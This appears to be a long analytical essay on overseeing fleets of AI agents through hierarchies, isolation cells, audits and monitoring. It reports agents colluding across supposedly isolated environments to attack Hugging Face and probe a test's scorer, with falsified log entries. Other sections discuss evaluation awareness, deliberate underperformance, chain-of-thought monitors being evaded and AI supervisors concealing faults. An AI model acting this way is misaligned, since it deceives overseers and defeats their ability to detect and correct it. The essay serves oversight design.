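Carlucci and colleagues looked for this kind of gap in published safety frameworks and laws. They found a named officer who could authorise the temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but no named person with the authority to pause or restrict a model's use. Companies may have assigned that authority privately. But even if safety staff have a command to stop one agent, they may not be able to withdraw its model from use across the company.

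Gaube and colleagues treat authority as one part of the ability to intervene, alongside skill, willingness and an understanding of the situation. The intervention must also be feasible at the time. A company could test all of these by having its safety staff stop an agent that a senior manager wants to keep running.

### Scenarios without probabilities

STPA can give a company a list of 35 causes of harm without indicating which is most likely. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately leave the causes unranked. They argue that a numerical estimate would need an accepted way to divide a loss of control into steps, a record of past catastrophes and reliable tests of how AI systems tend to behave. In their view, none of these exists, and numbers produced without them would look more certain than they are. Mylius also defends expert judgement where data are sparse and the possible harm is severe.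 He adds that a company can start with the losses it considers worst.

This defence works better for rare disasters than for everyday errors. With 4,000 problems an hour, the firm can use STPA's scenarios to decide what to measure, then count how often a warning gets lost or a supervisor responds late. For a disaster that has never happened, it can rank the scenarios by severity but won't know how much a safeguard has reduced the risk.

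### When the agent works against the limit

Unlike a boiler, an AI agent with a conflicting goal might look for gaps in its safety procedures. STPA can include this possibility. Mylius's whole analysis concerns an agent that its overseers do not trust, and Barrett and colleagues consider systems that obey commands only when doing so does not interfere with their own goals. The functional resonance method, however, assumes that people and systems do their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trying to evade its monitors would violate that assumption.

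Including an uncooperative agent in the scenarios doesn't make the list complete. If a constraint can fail by accident in 35 equally likely ways and the firm closes off 34 of them, the chance of an accidental failure falls by about 97 per cent. But an agent that searches for a way around the constraint may find the remaining one, so the same work could do little to reduce the risk it poses.

A limit enforced from outside the agent, like the spending cap in the payment software, depends less on the agent's cooperation. Carlucci and colleagues warn about stop commands that work only if the agent helps shut itself down. When normal shutdown fails, they suggest ending the process through the computing infrastructure, cutting the agent's network connection or withdrawing its credentials. These measures still depend on the agent having no other access that the diagram leaves out.

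Barrett and colleagues compare the problem to that of a chief executive who controls an organisation of thousands of people through a hierarchy, although the organisation as a whole is more capable than the executive. They concede that AI may differ in its speed and in the scale of deception it makes possible. They leave open whether their framework applies to AI far more capable than people.

They say that if nobody can control such a system, drawing its control structure could still help designers recognise this and decide not to build it. Using STPA this way is reasonable when the analysis produces a requirement that nobody can meet, such as human review of an action that must happen within a millisecond. It is less useful when every requirement appears to be met because the agent behaves well during tests.

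## Whether agents can be supervised separately

Each team supervisor in the firm watches ten agents, which is enough only if the team's work depends mostly on those ten. The firm's 1,000 agents form 499,500 possible pairs, of which only 4,500 are teammates. If agents in different teams affected each other as strongly as teammates do, the 100 team supervisors would be watching less than 1 per cent of the relationships that matter.

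In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) worked out when it makes sense to treat the parts of a large system separately. He argued that complex systems in nature and society are usually hierarchies of units within units, and that these hierarchies share properties whatever they are made of.

### The two watchmakers

Simon explains the advantage of such units with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Customers phone them often, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he stops to answer the phone, he loses only his work on the assembly he is putting together.

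Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a call while either man adds a part. Tempus gets through all 1,000 parts without a call in 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of his attempts, or about 44 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies, but he succeeds in 0.99¹⁰ of his attempts, or about nine in ten. A call costs Tempus about 100 parts' work on average and Hora about five. Simon combines these figures to estimate how much longer Tempus takes:

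(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99¹⁰/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 4,000.

This estimate is too high because it counts only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although a successful attempt takes ten. Counting every part that each man adds gives about 2.3 million for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of about 2,000. Hora's advantage also depends heavily on how often calls interrupt the work. If the chance of a call falls to 0.1 per cent for each part, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora.

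The parable is about building things, and it applies to supervision mainly when somebody halts an agent. If each team's work often reaches a usable state, halting one team wastes little work and does not disrupt the others.

Simon also describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. Similarly, a division supervisor can correct ten teams one at a time if each team's results show whether that team is at fault. But if a refund goes wrong only because of how three teams' actions combined, each team's results may look fine.

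### When a summary is enough

Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact much more within units than between them. Each unit then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only through their totals or averages.

His illustration is a building that loses no heat to the outside. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles that start at different temperatures. After several hours, the temperature is nearly even within each room but still differs between rooms, and after several days it is nearly even throughout. Once each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building's temperatures will change.

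A division supervisor who receives one figure per team relies on the same two conditions, that each team has settled internally and that other teams respond only to its total. A backlog figure can meet the second condition, because a team that falls behind affects the others through the number of claims it leaves in the queue. But if one agent writes a wrong exchange rate into notes that agents in four other teams use, the error reaches those teams as quickly as it reaches the agent's own teammates. There is then no period in which the team has settled and the firm has not, and the backlog figures may show nothing unusual.

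Simon notes that an outline leaves out detailed relations between the subparts of different parts. This loss is small if the system is nearly decomposable. In the firm, however, each report covers only one team, so no report shows the link through the notes.

Weak links can also add up. Each agent has nine teammates, and there are 990 agents outside its team. If a link to an agent outside the team is on average 1/110 as strong as a link to a teammate, the 990 agents together have as much effect as the nine teammates.

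### How agents in different teams affect one another

Simon thought near-decomposability was very common in human organisations, partly because a person can carry on only one conversation at a time. This limits how many colleagues anyone can deal with closely, so people interact more within departments than between them. AI agents can exchange messages with far more partners. A thousand of them can also read the same record within seconds, so an agent that writes to it can influence others it has never contacted. Telukunta and colleagues call this kind of coordination through a shared environment "stigmergy", a term from biology.

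Simon treated consumption as a similar exception in economies. Most industries interact strongly with only a few others, but consumers buy from nearly all of them. In an agent fleet, a shared memory, payment system or software library could likewise interact with nearly every agent.

Agents that run on the same AI model can fail together even if they never communicate. Suppose each of the firm's 100 teams is faulty on one day in 100. If the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more teams are faulty on the same day is less than one in a million. If the fault lies in the model they all use, all 100 teams may be faulty together on one day in 100. Both cases average one faulty team a day, but a board that can deal with only one or two teams at a time can manage only the first. An AI supervisor that runs on the same model may share the fault.

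### Failures that cause other failures

Telukunta and colleagues write the risk of a group of *n* agents as

R(group) = Σ Rᵢ + Σ φ(i, j) + higher-order terms.

Rᵢ is the risk from agent *i* alone, and φ(i, j) is the extra risk from the interaction of agents *i* and *j*, for instance because they use the same tool. Testing agents one at a time can estimate only the sum of the Rᵢ. If a firm doubles its agents from 1,000 to 2,000, that sum doubles, while the number of pairs rises about fourfold, to 1,999,000.

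The formula is an accounting identity that holds for every group, because its higher-order terms can take any value. Telukunta and colleagues concede that the interaction terms are hard to estimate in production. If risk means average loss, the formula may also miss the danger of teams sharing a model, since sharing one doesn't change the average number of faulty teams.

Their branching factor, *k*, is more useful. It is the average number of secondary failures each failure causes, and they want it below 1 even under the worst load. The table starts with ten failures and assumes *k* stays constant.

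| *k* | Total after one round | Total after five rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 47 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 21 | 77 | Grows until too few unaffected agents remain |
| 2 | 30 | 630 | Grows until too few unaffected agents remain |

If each failure causes an average of *k* others and *k* is below 1, the eventual total is the initial number of failures divided by 1 − *k*. A fleet at 0.9 is therefore much more fragile than one at 0.5, even though both meet the target of keeping *k* below 1. The same formula can be used to estimate the benefit of separating teams. Suppose there are 10 initial failures, and each failure causes 0.7 others within its team and 0.2 outside it. Cutting the links between teams lowers *k* from 0.9 to 0.7 and the eventual total from 100 to about 33.

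A company can guarantee a pass by averaging *k* over a finished cascade. The result is always below 1, because every secondary failure also counts as a failure. If ten failures grow to 1,000, for example, 990 of them are secondary and the average is 0.99. The warning sign appears in the early rounds, when ten failures cause 20 more. Telukunta and colleagues suggest replaying real traffic through a simulation of the whole fleet, which would let a company measure those rounds before an accident. They also recommend tracking the sizes of cascades, since a few can be very large even when the average is acceptable.

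### Agents that settle on a convention

Groups of agents can also develop a shared habit that none of them had at the start. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with a naming game. A program repeatedly paired agents at random, and each agent in a pair chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds. The instructions did not mention a wider population, and no reward depended on what the whole group did.

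Most trials used 24 agents, all running on one of four language models. With three of the models, all the agents were using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. The fourth and least advanced model took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also converged, at a similar speed.

Some letters won much more often than others, even when the agents' first choices showed no preference. In one two-letter version, agents with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third interaction, agents chose it 56.3 per cent of the time in the most likely situations. The agents responded differently to equivalent histories, and repeated play magnified the difference.

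Ashery and colleagues conclude that this collective bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents. That conclusion may need qualifying, because they found the bias's source by giving single agents particular histories and recording the next choice. A tester could do the same, but the number of histories grows quickly. If agents remember five rounds, there are 1,024 possible histories with two letters to choose from and 10 billion with ten.

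They then took groups that had already converged on one letter and added agents that always chose the other. The share of such agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a well-behaved majority will keep a fleet's habits stable.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may have been repeating published research on coordination games. The two researchers described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most recognised it as a coordination game and knew that a player should repeat a successful choice, but fewer predicted that the whole group would converge. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that recognising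 the game is not enough, because agents must still adapt to the choices they encounter.

The dispute matters most to researchers who want to use AI agents as stand-ins for people. An overseer still has to account for a group's convergence, even if it happens because the members know the theory. The random pairing is a more serious limit, since it leaves out the boundaries that a hierarchy depends on. Ashery and colleagues accept that a more realistic network could change the results considerably.

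### How often recorded failures involve interaction

Telukunta and colleagues report that 82 per cent of documented agent failures crossed the layers of their framework, which are the single agent, the group of agents, human supervision and fleet operations. This is not strong evidence against supervising agents separately, because a failure can cross two layers without involving a second agent, as when poor monitoring makes one agent's failure worse.

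Of the study's 62 incidents, which date from 2023 to July 2026, 35 came from the AI Incident Database, 26 from company and researcher reports, and one from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Each incident has one primary layer, and 51 also have at least one secondary layer. Interaction between agents was the primary layer in only seven incidents but played some part in 27 per cent of all 62.

The coding rules lower the primary figure because they assign each incident to the earliest layer that could have stopped it. The low agreement between the two coding models on secondary layers makes the 27 per cent uncertain. Its effect on the 82 per cent is less clear, since coders can agree that an incident had a secondary layer but disagree about which one.

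Public reports also over-represent spectacular failures, and few companies yet run large groups of interacting agents, so the study can't show how often such groups fail. It does indicate that most failures recorded so far began where a better-designed single agent could have stopped them, which is a reason to keep supervising individual agents.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

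OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Each agent worked in its own enclosed environment, but all the environments used the same internal software repository, which was not designed to keep users apart. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

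These agents would have appeared as separate units on a diagram of the control structure, but they had the same kind of task, and about 95 per cent of those in the attack were copies of one research model. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Many agents therefore had impossible tasks, which gave them a common reason to look for a way to cheat before they had any contact with each other.

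Once the agents were in contact, they created lines of authority that their overseers had not set up. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed its assignments on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack soon took part in it.

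Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A supervisor who saw only one score per agent might have recorded a failure, even though the action had helped hundreds of other agents. The agents' summaries would have been misleading even if every score had been correct.

OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information, though METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. METR also used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, for much of the analysis, and could not rule out that they had misled it. This casts more doubt on METR's account of how the agents it investigated reasoned than on its account of the scale of the exchange, which it took from a copy of the message board.

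The incident proves that separation can fail on a large scale, but it can't be used to estimate how often separation fails among ordinary business agents. These agents were working on hacking tasks with some safeguards deliberately turned off, and an OpenAI researcher noted that their training had rewarded collaboration in certain cases. METR studied only agents that had used the board, so its data don't show how likely an agent was to find it.

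### Isolating the teams

The most direct solution is to enforce the separation between teams. Telukunta and colleagues recommend dividing a fleet into isolation cells with separate budgets and limits on traffic between them. If the firm made each team a cell, a failure that spread only through contact between agents could affect at most ten of them.

Separating the teams reduces cooperation. If one team discovers a new kind of fraud, the other 99 don't learn of it until a supervisor tells them, and two teams may each refund the same order because neither can see the other's records. Some sharing is also hard to remove, since all the teams pay from the same accounts.

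Isolating agents from one another does not stop them from sharing the faults of a common model. Telukunta and colleagues therefore recommend using different models for critical work, or proof that copies of the same model fail independently. If half of the firm's teams used a second model, a fault found in only one model would affect at most half of the teams. However, the firm would have to test two models after every update, and one of them might be worse at the job.

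The firm also needs to test the separation between cells. It could place a harmless marker in one cell and check whether it turns up in another, which would reveal accidental leaks. To find the leaks an uncooperative agent might use, the firm would have to set agents to look for them. The search would have to cover every service the cells share, even those nobody thinks of as a means of communication.

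### Supervising the links

If agents need to cooperate, overseers can monitor their interactions. Telukunta and colleagues propose a register in which each agent's owners declare the memory, tools and other agents it will use. Software would block any agent with an undeclared link from starting. Shared records would name the agent that wrote them and expire after a set time, and automatic circuit breakers would cut a link when errors began to spread.

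A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, too many to watch separately. Routing all exchanges through one shared store reduces these to 1,000 connections, but the whole firm then depends on that store, and a fault in it affects everyone. A register of links also covers only those that people know about, so it would not have included the one between OpenAI's agents.

Reading the traffic is expensive too. The agents in the Hugging Face incident produced more than 500 messages and files an hour. If each took 90 seconds to read, which is the time a team supervisor has for a problem, about 14 people would have had to be reading at all times. METR used AI services worth roughly $400,000 to analyse the records afterwards. It also found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small-scale falsified entries, so whoever monitors the agents needs records that the agents cannot change.

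Companies have few ready-made tools for supervising how agents interact in groups. Telukunta and colleagues examined the public documentation of 22 tools for running agents and found that three partly covered these interactions and none fully did. Some companies may have built their own tools, which public documentation would not show.

The firm must also decide who acts on what the watchers find. Of its 499,500 pairs of agents, 450,000 are in different divisions, and the lowest body with authority over both agents in those pairs is the board. Unless someone else is allowed to settle disputes across divisions, close supervision of the links will send the board a large amount of detail.

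### Without a single chain of command

Simon himself observed that formal hierarchy exists only on paper, because people in real organisations deal with each other through many other channels. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, recalls that the idea of hierarchy was challenged when researchers began to apply complexity theory to organisations. Two older ideas offer ways to spread authority instead of passing every dispute between divisions upwards.

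In 1945 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch used the term heterarchy for a nervous system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no value is highest. In an organisation, the term usually means that different parts take the lead on different matters. The firm's fraud office might overrule a division about a suspected theft, while the division overrules the fraud office about a customer's deadline. The people nearest the problem can then act at once, but a case that is both a suspected theft and an urgent claim could pass between the two until somebody decides which prevails.

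The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which several independent decision-making bodies have overlapping responsibilities. She found that people who shared fisheries, forests or irrigation systems often managed them well without one central authority. These people could talk to and monitor each other, and they suffered the consequences of overuse. AI agents bear no such losses, so her evidence supports giving authority to several groups of human overseers more than it supports letting the agents govern themselves.

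Overlapping authority can catch more errors but adds delay. Suppose three offices can each stop a payment, and each misses 10 per cent of the wrong payments and stops 2 per cent of the correct ones. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.1 per cent of wrong payments but stop almost 6 per cent of correct ones. If all three rely on the same AI model and miss the same cases, they still miss 10 per cent of wrong payments.

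Such offices also need a rule for emergencies. The firm could let each office stop the agents in its own area and require agreement only to restart them. This would guard against an office waiting for another to act, but an office that stopped its agents by mistake could hold up everyone else's work.

In July 2026, Hugging Face could shut out OpenAI's agents without having authority over them, because it controlled its own servers. METR reports that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after hundreds of them began working on the attack. By then, many of the agents' runs had ended, for reasons METR could not establish.

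## What is lost between the agents and the top

Hugging Face could act on what happened on its own servers. The board of the firm with 1,000 agents does not see refunds directly. It relies on reports passed up through the team and division supervisors, who also pass its commands down.

### Why later layers cannot restore what earlier ones drop

Suppose the board wants to know whether an agent paid an invalid claim. The agent reports to its team supervisor, who reports to the division supervisor, who reports to the board. Write X for the fact, Y for the agent's report and Z for the report that reaches the board. If each report depends on the fact only through the report before it, the data processing inequality applies:

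I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

The left side is the mutual information between the fact and the board's report, which measures how much the board can learn about the fact from that report. It cannot exceed what the team supervisor could learn from the agent's report, and the two are equal only if no relevant information is lost on the way. A division supervisor can compare and interpret the teams' reports, but cannot recover a fact missing from them without another source, such as the customer.

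*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the inequality to AI agents. An agent with the full context can in principle do at least as well as one that works from messages about it. *PACE* (2026) notes that this holds only if both designs use the same total amount of reasoning and the single agent reasons as well over a long context as over a short one. A human board doesn't meet the second condition, because nobody can read the records of 4,000 problems an hour. The inequality therefore describes a loss from reporting, but it doesn't show that the board would do better without supervisors.

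To quantify the loss, suppose valid and invalid payments are equally likely and each report reverses the answer 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A perfectly reliable answer would carry 1 bit of information.

| Report | Chance that it is wrong | Information about the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to team supervisor | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Team supervisor to division supervisor | 18% | 0.32 bits |
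| Division supervisor to board | 24.4% | 0.20 bits |

The chance of at least one error in three reports is 27.1 per cent, but two errors cancel out, so the chance that the board receives a wrong report is 24.4 per cent. If only 1 per cent of payments are invalid, about 97 per cent of the reports of invalid payments that reach the board are false.

Real losses are often less random than this. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026), which follows evidence through a system of AI agents, observes that what disappears depends on how the rule for cutting data interacts with the shape of the data. If each team reports only its ten largest refunds, the division won't see a fraud made up of hundreds of $20 refunds, even if it collects the same report for another month.

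More detailed records can have the same gap. In another of Janssen's examples, a log shows that one agent read confidential documents about a deal and another sent a message to a trading desk, but not whether information passed between the two agents.

### What an independent audit adds

Suppose an auditor asks the customer instead of reading the reports, and gives the answer directly to the board. The auditor is also wrong 10 per cent of the time, but the auditor's errors are independent of everyone else's. When the auditor and the division disagree, the board should believe the auditor, so its error falls from 24.4 to 10 per cent. Its information about the payment rises from 0.20 to 0.60 bits.

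The ordinary reports are still useful because comparing them with the auditor's shows the board which cases to investigate further. The board is wrong only 3.5 per cent of the time when the two agree, which happens in about 70 per cent of cases, and about a quarter of the time when they disagree.

All of this depends on the auditor having a source of information other than the agent. An auditor who reads the agent's report perfectly is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, because the agent is wrong that often. The division's report then adds nothing to what the auditor already has. Beer's direct audit, System 3*, therefore needs access to customers and bank records as well as the agents' logs. His alarm line, the algedonic channel, prevents only the information losses in the layers it skips.

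### Summaries written from other summaries

AI supervisors that keep a running summary may write each new version from the last one. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured the resulting loss in 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one setup, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered them all. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. The games' designers could state all the rules within that limit.

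All six AI models in the experiment learned less in the chain than as a single agent, losing between 19 and 48 per cent of what the single agent gained from experience. Changing the agent did not cause the loss, since new agents that received the complete record did about as well as one that had played every round.

The notes improved when their writers could consult the record of all earlier rounds. With the limit still at 300 characters, the two strongest models recovered 70 and 82 per cent of their losses in the ten games where each had lost most. These figures probably overstate the recovery, since bad luck likely contributed to the losses in those games. Across all 56 games, one of these models still recovered about 60 per cent of its loss. Asking the writers to cite evidence, or to keep a ledger of what was confirmed and what remained open, helped little.

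Rules that a model could work out within two rounds mostly survived. The losses came from rules that took longer, because each writer had seen only part of the pattern and left out observations that did not yet mean anything. A division supervisor who updates last week's summary every Friday could miss a slow fraud in the same way. Liu does not claim that the losses would be the same size in real work as in these artificial games. The firm can remedy the problem by keeping the original records and having each summary written from them, which takes little more than storage and reading time.

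### How much of an instruction arrives

Part of each command is also lost on the way down. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If that fraction is α at every step, a hierarchy of *n* levels delivers αⁿ⁻¹ of what the top intended. The firm has four levels, so commands pass through three steps. If 90 per cent survives each step, about 73 per cent (0.9³) reaches the agents.

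Williamson took the idea partly from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings from one person to the next. In one case, a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after 18 people had each copied the previous person's sketch. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) recounts how Williamson used such losses to explain why firms do not grow without limit. With ten subordinates under each superior, another layer multiplies the workforce by ten but the useful work only by nine. The firm's 1,000 agents do the useful work of 729, and with one more layer, 10,000 agents would do the useful work of 6,561.

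The firm could instead remove a layer by having each superior supervise 32 subordinates, which would make two steps enough for 1,024 agents. But each superior would have less time for each subordinate, and the flatter firm would deliver more of the board's intentions only if at least 85.4 per cent of them survived each step.

The formula also assumes that nobody checks whether the instruction arrived. The economists Marris and Mueller argued that, with effective monitoring, organisations could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than the original. This is true of copies, but a board can compare what the agents did with what it wanted and repeat the instruction where the two differ. If the repeat fails as often as the first attempt, and independently of it, about 93 per cent of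 the board's intentions get through. The board needs good reports to do this, so when information is lost on the way up, it is harder for the board to correct instructions that were lost on the way down.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn conclude from a simulation that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. By "uncontrollable" they mean that control falls so low that those at the top can no longer find out what is wrong. This result follows from the equation they chose for how communication changes over time, and "eventually" could mean months or centuries.

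Chains of AI agents can be longer than a firm's chain of command. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that, if each handover loses 3 per cent of the original intent, five handovers lose about 14 per cent and ten lose about 26. It recommends that no agent pass on more authority than it received. This limits the harm an agent can do by misunderstanding an instruction, though it doesn't make the instruction more accurate.

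### When a requirement becomes a suggestion

It is unclear what it means for 73 per cent of an instruction to survive. If the board forbids refunds above $200 without approval, the figure could mean that 73 per cent of the agents obey, that every agent obeys in 73 per cent of cases, or that the agents receive most of the wording but not the part about approval.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a condition that a message still mentions and one that still restricts what the next agent does. In the experiments, an AI reviewer noticed that a request lacked something it needed, such as permission to share a document. A model then wrote a handover in a separate call, and an agent that saw the handover but not the full policy chose an action. When the handover stated the condition in full, no agent chose a forbidden action.

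Other handovers often described the missing approval as a formality. After several simulated rounds of summarising, 97.2 per cent of handovers no longer presented the condition as binding, and 31.9 per cent of the agents took the forbidden action. When the handover left the approval to be sorted out later, fewer handovers failed to present the condition as binding (76.7 per cent), but more agents took the forbidden action (60.8 per cent).

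The remedy was to restore four facts to the handover: that the agent must stop, what is missing, who can supply it and what to do in the meantime. On 64 damaged handovers, this cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2 per cent to zero. Telling the last agent to check for authorisation cut it to 1.6 per cent, but left the handover damaged for anyone else who relied on it.

These rates may not resemble those in a working company. The tasks were synthetic, a single model response simulated all the rounds of summarising, and the acting agent's instructions allowed it to proceed despite mere caveats. The four facts are still a sensible checklist. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly recommends that whoever delegates a task also hand over the authority, the boundaries and the intent behind it.

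An agent can also drift from its instructions without any handover, as intermediate results crowd out the original task over a long run. Wang and colleagues suggest repeating the original task to the agent at intervals. The firm could do the same with the board's exact wording, so no supervisor has to paraphrase it. It can build its most important limits into the payment software, so they don't depend on anyone's retelling.

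### Corrections that arrive late

An accurate correction may still come too late. Suppose each agent completes an action every five seconds. If a team supervisor reacts to a fault within 90 seconds, the agent completes 18 more actions. If the problem instead spends 15 minutes with the team, 15 with the division and 20 with the board, and the board's command takes ten minutes to come back down, the agent completes 720. If all 1,000 agents share the fault, they complete 720,000. A good decision at the top can't undo any irreversible actions among these, as with the stop command that came too late for the coding agent.

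Delay can also make a sensible correction cause a new disturbance. In the earlier example of two divisions with a shared queue, each division saw the current figure and corrected half the gap, which returned the queue to its target of 100 in one step. The table shows what happens after the queue jumps from 100 to 150 if the divisions see the figure from one round before.

| Round | Current figure, each corrects half the gap | Old figure, each corrects half | Old figure, each corrects an eighth |
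|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 138 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 4 | 100 | 50 | 116 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 109 |
| 6 | 100 | 150 | 105 |

Using the old figure, the divisions keep correcting a backlog they have already cleared, and the queue swings between 50 and 150 indefinitely. Smaller corrections avoid the overshoot but take much longer. The divisions could also keep a shared record of the corrections each has made since the figure was current, and subtract these before acting.

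A board that sees figures a month old should likewise adjust refund limits in small steps, or wait to see the effect of one change before making another. This doesn't apply to a halt, because the board wants its full effect at once.

### Reports from the party under supervision

The arithmetic so far assumes that every error is unintentional. But a supervisor who reports on a team is also reporting on his or her own work.

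Suppose 5 per cent of teams have a fault in a given week. Supervisors who always report that all is well are wrong 5 per cent of the time, and their reports carry no information about which teams have faults. Honest supervisors who make mistakes 10 per cent of the time are wrong twice as often, but their reports carry about 0.12 bits of information about each team. A board that judges supervisors by how often their reports are correct would therefore prefer the ones who always report that all is well.

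A supervisor whose team's budget depends on having few faults can produce such a result without lying, by leaving out the doubtful cases. An AI supervisor could learn to do the same if its training rewarded low fault counts. Janssen makes the related point that a record can be legible, in that it contains everything an investigator needs to settle a question, even if whoever produced it left things out or labelled them falsely.

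Inspections can deter a team from hiding faults if the expected penalty exceeds what the team saves. If hiding a fault saves $100, and inspectors reopen 1 per cent of cases and always recognise a hidden fault, the penalty must exceed $10,000. That is a large penalty for a person, and an AI supervisor has no salary to lose, so with AI supervisors the firm would have to rely more on finding hidden faults than on deterring concealment.

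### Systems that recognise a test

An AI system has evaluation awareness if it can tell a test from ordinary work. Suppose an agent recognises 80 per cent of tests. It never breaks a rule when it recognises a test, but it does so in 10 per cent of all other cases. Testers will measure a violation rate of 2 per cent, and more tests of the same kind will make that figure more precise but no closer to 10 per cent.

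OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The overview does not report how often Astra recognises a test or underperforms unprompted. In the Hugging Face attack, agents went to great lengths to learn how a test's scorer worked, which suggests that AI systems can investigate how people evaluate them without being told to.

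Economists have studied the same problem with employees. In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978), Calvo and Wellisz argued that loss of control may limit a firm's size if employees know when their supervisors are watching, but that the height of the hierarchy imposes no limit if employees can't tell when they are being watched. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result and cite a mathematical refutation by Camacho and White.

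Unpredictable checks have a clear advantage over recognisable tests. If inspectors choose a random sample of refunds after the agents have paid them, no agent can behave well only in the sampled cases. The inspectors also don't need to build a test that looks like real work. But the inspectors find a wrong refund only after the money has gone, so the firm still needs tests for actions whose harm it can't accept even once.

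### Written reasoning as evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A human or automated monitor can read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of a harmful plan. It is attractive as evidence because it may reveal the plan before the agent acts, but it is also a report written by the agent under supervision. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

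In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. On certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial".

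OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it says Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

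That last figure is hard to interpret if the flags depend partly on written reasoning. Suppose Sol had misbehaved 100 times and the monitors had caught 80 cases. Forty flags for Astra could mean either 50 cases of misbehaviour caught at the same rate or 100 caught at half that rate. The number of flags alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, though OpenAI's other alignment tests favour the first.

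Future models may be even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that can do more of its computation without writing it out, alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

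The firm can rely on an agent's written reasoning more when it reveals wrongdoing than when it doesn't. If an agent writes that it plans to pay a thief, the team supervisor has good grounds to hold the payment. If it writes nothing suspicious, the supervisor has only a weak reason to release the payment, which gets weaker as models gain control over what they write. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

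### Keeping only what the decision needs

Defenders of layered reporting can reply that the board doesn't need to know everything. A short report can keep all the information relevant to the board's decision without violating the data processing inequality. Suppose the board's rule is to halt refunds whenever the firm overpays by more than $50,000 in an hour. If each team reports its total overpayment for the hour and each division adds up ten of these totals, the board will make the same decision as it would with every record.

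In their experiments, Sun and colleagues found that 25 per cent of the handovers no longer conveyed the condition as binding after light summarising. No agent took a forbidden action, so the loss was harmless for that one decision.

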